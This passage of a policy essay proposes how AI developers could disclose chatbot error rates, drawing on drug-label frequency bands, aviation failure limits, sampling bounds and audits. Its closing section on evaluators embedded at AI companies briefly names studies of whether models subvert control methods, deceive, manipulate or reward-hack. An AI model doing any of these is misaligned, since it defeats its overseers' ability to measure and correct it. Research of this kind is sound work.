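Bajaj proposes a failure budget for each type of use. The budget per 1,000 requests is 1 point for decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The strictest budget would therefore permit 33 critical failures per 100,000 requests, 33 times the maximum rate that Pieces advertised.

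The budget also depends on how the company classifies its product. If the invented assistant's emergency errors are critical and all its other errors are low-severity, it uses about 3.7 points per 1,000 answers, which is within the customer-service budget. If the company classifies the emergency answers separately as medical triage, they use 300 points per 1,000, and the limit is 1. The budget counts only failures that somebody notices, so a company could also meet it by monitoring less. The paper's own example also needs correcting, because it puts a credit system's budget use at 50% when the formula gives 5%.

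Academic checklists focus on method. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist for medical studies of language models, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. STREAM, from the same year, covers tests for chemical and biological dangers and includes how developers validated any automatic grader. NIST's 2026 work on the uncertainty of benchmark scores serves a similar purpose. These documents make a result easier to judge and repeat, with little extra work for anyone who kept good records. But a company could follow them carefully and still report a test that contained no emergencies.

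### Precedents from medicine and aviation

Medicine leaflets in the European Union sort side effects by frequency. A side effect is very common if it affects at least 1 patient in 10, common if at least 1 in 100, uncommon if at least 1 in 1,000, rare if at least 1 in 10,000, and very rare below that. Another category covers side effects whose frequency is unknown.

The figure is a share of the people who take the medicine, so it stays relevant to the reader. The invented assistant's wrong emergency answers would be "rare" as a share of all answers (1 in 10,000) but "very common" as a share of emergency answers (1 in 10).

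The European Commission's guideline for these labels uses the rule of three. If doctors report a side effect that never appeared among 3,600 patients in trials, the manufacturer must list it as "rare" rather than "very rare", because its frequency could be as high as 1 in 1,200. By the same rule, a chatbot developer that found no failures in 520 test cases would have to report a failure rate of "up to 1 in 173" instead of 0%.

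Drug regulators define seriousness separately from frequency. A reaction is serious if, for example, it causes death, threatens life, requires a hospital stay or leaves a lasting disability. An AI developer could use a similar definition for wrong medical answers.

Aviation goes further and limits how often each kind of failure may happen. US and European guidance for large aircraft uses these limits:

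| Effect of the failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Test flights alone can't show that an aircraft meets the last limit because, by the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often parts fail and whether their backups fail independently. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

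This calculation doesn't work well for a language model. Nobody has a list of its parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of the model is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Aviation regulators don't accept a calculated failure probability for ordinary flight software either. Instead, they require stricter development and checking where a fault would be more serious. AI regulators could adopt the principle that worse failures must be rarer, but a limit of 1 in a billion for chatbots would be impossible to verify.

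### A minimum statement

A useful statement could fit on one page. It would need these items:

- What counts as an error, with examples. The definition should include dangerous omissions, such as leaving out the advice to call an ambulance.
- The denominator. The same results can give very different percentages for claims, answers and users.
- The source and dates of the sample. Readers need to know whether the cases came from ordinary use, and when, because the mix of questions changes, for example around an election.
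- The version tested, including its default settings, search tools and filters. A result for the model alone may not apply to the product.
- The share of requests that the system declined or answered unreadably. Otherwise a company can improve its error rate by refusing difficult questions.
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong in each direction. The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks in an airline benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them.
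- Error rates for named high-stakes slices, with each slice's share of use. These are the figures that matter to someone with a medical emergency.
- The number of errors at each level of severity, with upper confidence bounds. Counts let readers apply their own weights, and the bounds show how much a small test could have missed.
- Results on hard cases, under a separate label, so that readers don't mistake them for everyday accuracy.
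- Known serious incidents, the fix for each, and the result of a retest. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had updated their software.

### The invented assistant, before and after

The invented assistant's advertisement might originally say:

> "Our assistant is 99.3% accurate."

Suppose its developer then has reviewers check 10,000 answers drawn at random from those given in June, and has doctors check 500 answers drawn at random from that month's medical emergencies. They find these errors:

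| Severity | Errors in 10,000 random answers | Upper bound | Errors in 500 emergency answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 59 | 0.73% | 20 | 5.8% |
| Serious | 9 | 0.16% | 18 | 5.3% |
| Critical | 0 | 0.03% | 12 | 3.9% |
| All | 68 | 0.83% | 50 | 12.5% |

The random sample contains no critical errors, partly because only about 10 of its 10,000 answers concern emergencies. The new advertisement could say:

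> "In June, 99.3% of our assistant's answers were correct. In medical emergencies, 1 answer in 10 was wrong, and about 1 in 40 could have caused death or lasting injury."

A linked page would define the severity levels and give the rest of the statement. It might show that the assistant declined 2% of all requests but 13% of those about emergencies, and that it correctly answered 62% of deliberately hard questions. It might also describe an incident in May, when the assistant told someone with chest pain to wait until morning. After the fix, the developer asked 300 similar questions without a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate for such questions at 1%.

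The page would also report that reviewers wrongly flagged about 0.1% of correct answers in a recheck. At that rate, about 10 of the 68 answers flagged as errors in the random sample were probably correct.

### What to ask of which products

A disclosure standard could reasonably ask any company that advertises an accuracy figure to explain what it counted as an error, what denominator it used, what sample it tested, which version of the product it tested, how it treated abstentions, and who or what graded the answers. A company that ran a proper test should already have this information. Results from tests on hard cases should also be labeled as such wherever they appear. The advertisement could stay short and link to the explanation.

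Severity counts, separate results for slices of the data, and incident records take more work to produce than an overall accuracy figure, and are worth it mainly where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Software that suggests drug doses needs a panel to count its critical errors, but an app that identifies garden birds doesn't.

The stricter duty should depend on how people use a product as well as on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI's estimates of conversations about suicide show that a general chatbot can have a very large number of high-stakes uses. The duty should also apply to companies that advertise no accuracy figure. Otherwise, a developer with a high error rate on emergencies could avoid the duty by removing the 99.3% figure from its website.

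### Objections

Grading conversations about illness or suicide may require someone to read them, which is a serious privacy problem for users. Publishing only totals keeps the conversations from the public, but reviewers still see them. Removing names helps, though a detailed medical history can still identify someone. Asking for consent is better, but people who agree may ask the AI different questions than people who refuse.

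Software could do some of the reading. OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, which analyses customers' content without giving OpenAI staff access to it, discards the data afterwards and keeps only narrowly defined signals of abuse. A similar system could instead run an automatic grader and keep only the error counts. People would still have to read some answers, perhaps from users who had agreed to it, to measure the grader's mistakes.

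Checking answers is hardest for small firms. At three minutes each, checking 10,000 answers takes 500 hours. A small firm could check 1,000 in 50 hours and publish the wider bounds. If it found no critical errors, its upper bound on the critical error rate would be 0.3% instead of 0.03%. Most firms could therefore meet a standard that requires them to report the bounds their sample supports but doesn't fix the sample size. Products for high-stakes uses should still have a minimum sample size, because a hospital can't learn much from 20 answers.

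Error counts would give competitors very little help in building a better model, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold them. Detailed usage shares might reveal something about a company's customers, so the company could round them or give them to a regulator instead of publishing them. A company could also reasonably delay releasing the details of a failure that attackers could exploit, provided it reports that the failure exists.

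AI errors have no agreed severity scale, and a single scale would not work well for both medical advice and translation. Each field could start with a few levels defined by consequences, as drug regulators do for side effects. Graders will still disagree about borderline cases, so companies should publish examples and how often graders agreed. Waiting for a perfect scale would leave only the error count, which does not reflect severity.

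People will misread some of the figures. In a 2004 study by Knapp, Raynor and Berry, patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put their own risk at 18% on average. Those told the actual rate, 0.04%, still overestimated their risk, but put it at about 2%. Plain counts such as "50 of 500" are therefore safer than words like "rare", though some readers will still mistake the emergency error rate for the overall one.

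A company could also choose slices that make its product look better. Suppose the invented assistant's developer combines its 1,000 emergency answers with 99,000 ordinary health questions that have a 0.5% error rate. The new "health" slice is 99.4% accurate, slightly better than the product as a whole. To prevent this, regulators or professional bodies could define the main slices for each field, and companies could name any others before testing and publish all the results. An auditor should be free to add slices the company didn't expect.

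The objection that disclosure punishes the firms that look hardest for failures is harder to answer. If a rival with an equally good assistant checks only 20 emergency answers, the rival has a 62% chance of finding no critical errors, while the developer that checked 500 has to report 12. Reporting upper bounds would correct much of this unfairness, because the rival's bound would be 14% even if it found no errors, compared with 3.9% for the more careful developer.

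Incident reports still have this problem even with bounds, because a firm with better monitoring will discover more incidents. Aviation has a partial solution. US pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within 10 days. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for failures that a company promptly reports and fixes, and keep the heaviest penalties for concealment. Companies would still get bad publicity, but it would hurt them less if competitors had to publish the same information.

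### Who checks the figures

Publication alone is the cheapest check. Customers, journalists and competitors can look for contradictions, especially if a company publishes raw counts. For example, the raw counts in the Metropolitan Police's deployment log expose a mistake in one of the log's percentages. But readers can't tell whether a company left bad answers out of the sample.

A confidential filing could give a regulator details that are commercially sensitive or unsafe to publish. This works only if the regulator asks the right questions and has staff who can assess the answers. Users learn nothing unless the regulator publishes its findings. Voluntary contact cannot replace a duty to file, as the UK's data protection regulator found when nobody told it about bias in police facial recognition.

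An auditor who draws its own sample from the logs can detect selective reporting. If 1,000 random answers from the invented assistant contain about 7 errors, the advertised 99.3% accuracy looks sound. If the true error rate were 2%, the auditor would have a 96% chance of finding at least 13 errors, a count that would be very unlikely if the advertised figure were correct. The auditor could also have doctors grade the answers about emergencies separately.

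The logs might be incomplete. The auditor could send 300 questions through ordinary accounts and check whether they all appear in the logs. If they do, at most about 1% of similar questions are missing. Some should be questions the product gets wrong, in case the company deletes only the failures.

An auditor who only rechecks the company's arithmetic adds much less than one who also checks the data behind it. Edgeworth Analytics confirmed ShotSpotter's calculation, but that calculation relied on police officers to report errors. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one who asks few questions, so a regulator should approve auditors for high-stakes products.

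For everyday accuracy, publishing the figures and auditing randomly chosen logs seems the best value. A confidential filing can cover the details that shouldn't be public. Putting evaluators inside the company gives them the most information, but it is expensive, and so far companies have used it for other questions.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have often needed the developer's permission to publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

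In October 2026 Anthropic offered broader terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions.

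Redactions can still remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know evidence is missing but can't assess it themselves.

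OpenAI followed in November with narrower, temporary arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will examine alignment (whether models act as intended), safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, but they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted).

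Apollo soon complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that these evaluators will measure everyday accuracy. Transluce's review comes closest because it covers deception, which includes misleading answers, but it checks the quality of OpenAI's tests and doesn't count wrong answers in ordinary use. Both companies could extend the arrangements by letting evaluators draw random samples of conversations under strict privacy rules. The evaluators would need doctors and other specialists to grade the answers, and a guarantee that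 the company couldn't redact the error counts.
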